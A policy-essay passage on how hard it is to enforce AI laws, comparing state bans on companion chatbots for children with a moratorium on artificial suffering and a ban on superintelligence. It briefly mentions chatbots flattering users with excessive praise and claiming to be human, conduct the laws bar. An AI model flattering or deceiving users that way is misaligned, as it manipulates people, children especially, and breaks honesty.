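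Of the banned features, a claim to be human is fairly easy to recognise, but excessive praise is harder. New York bars "flattery" and California bars praise that is "disproportionate to the context", and two investigators could easily disagree about whether a chatbot had praised a child's poem too much. Chatbots also vary their answers, so one bad reply in 10,000 may not show that a company failed to take reasonable measures. And no company checks the age of someone who runs an open-weight model at home. Unlike a ban on superintelligence, a ban on romantic chatbots for children is worthwhile despite that gap, because it still helps the children it does reach.

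The same approach fails for suffering because investigators would not know what to look for. A recording of Maya saying that it misses its dog would prove a breach of New York's law, but it would not show whether the system felt anything. In that respect, Metzinger's moratorium would be harder to enforce than a ban on superintelligence, for which inspectors can at least count chips and test abilities.

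The lopsided votes for companion laws are also weak evidence that legislators would accept a broader ban. OpenAI could support Adam's Law because the law would let it keep its teenage customers and continue developing the same models. A ban on superintelligence would require the company to give up what Altman calls its main purpose.
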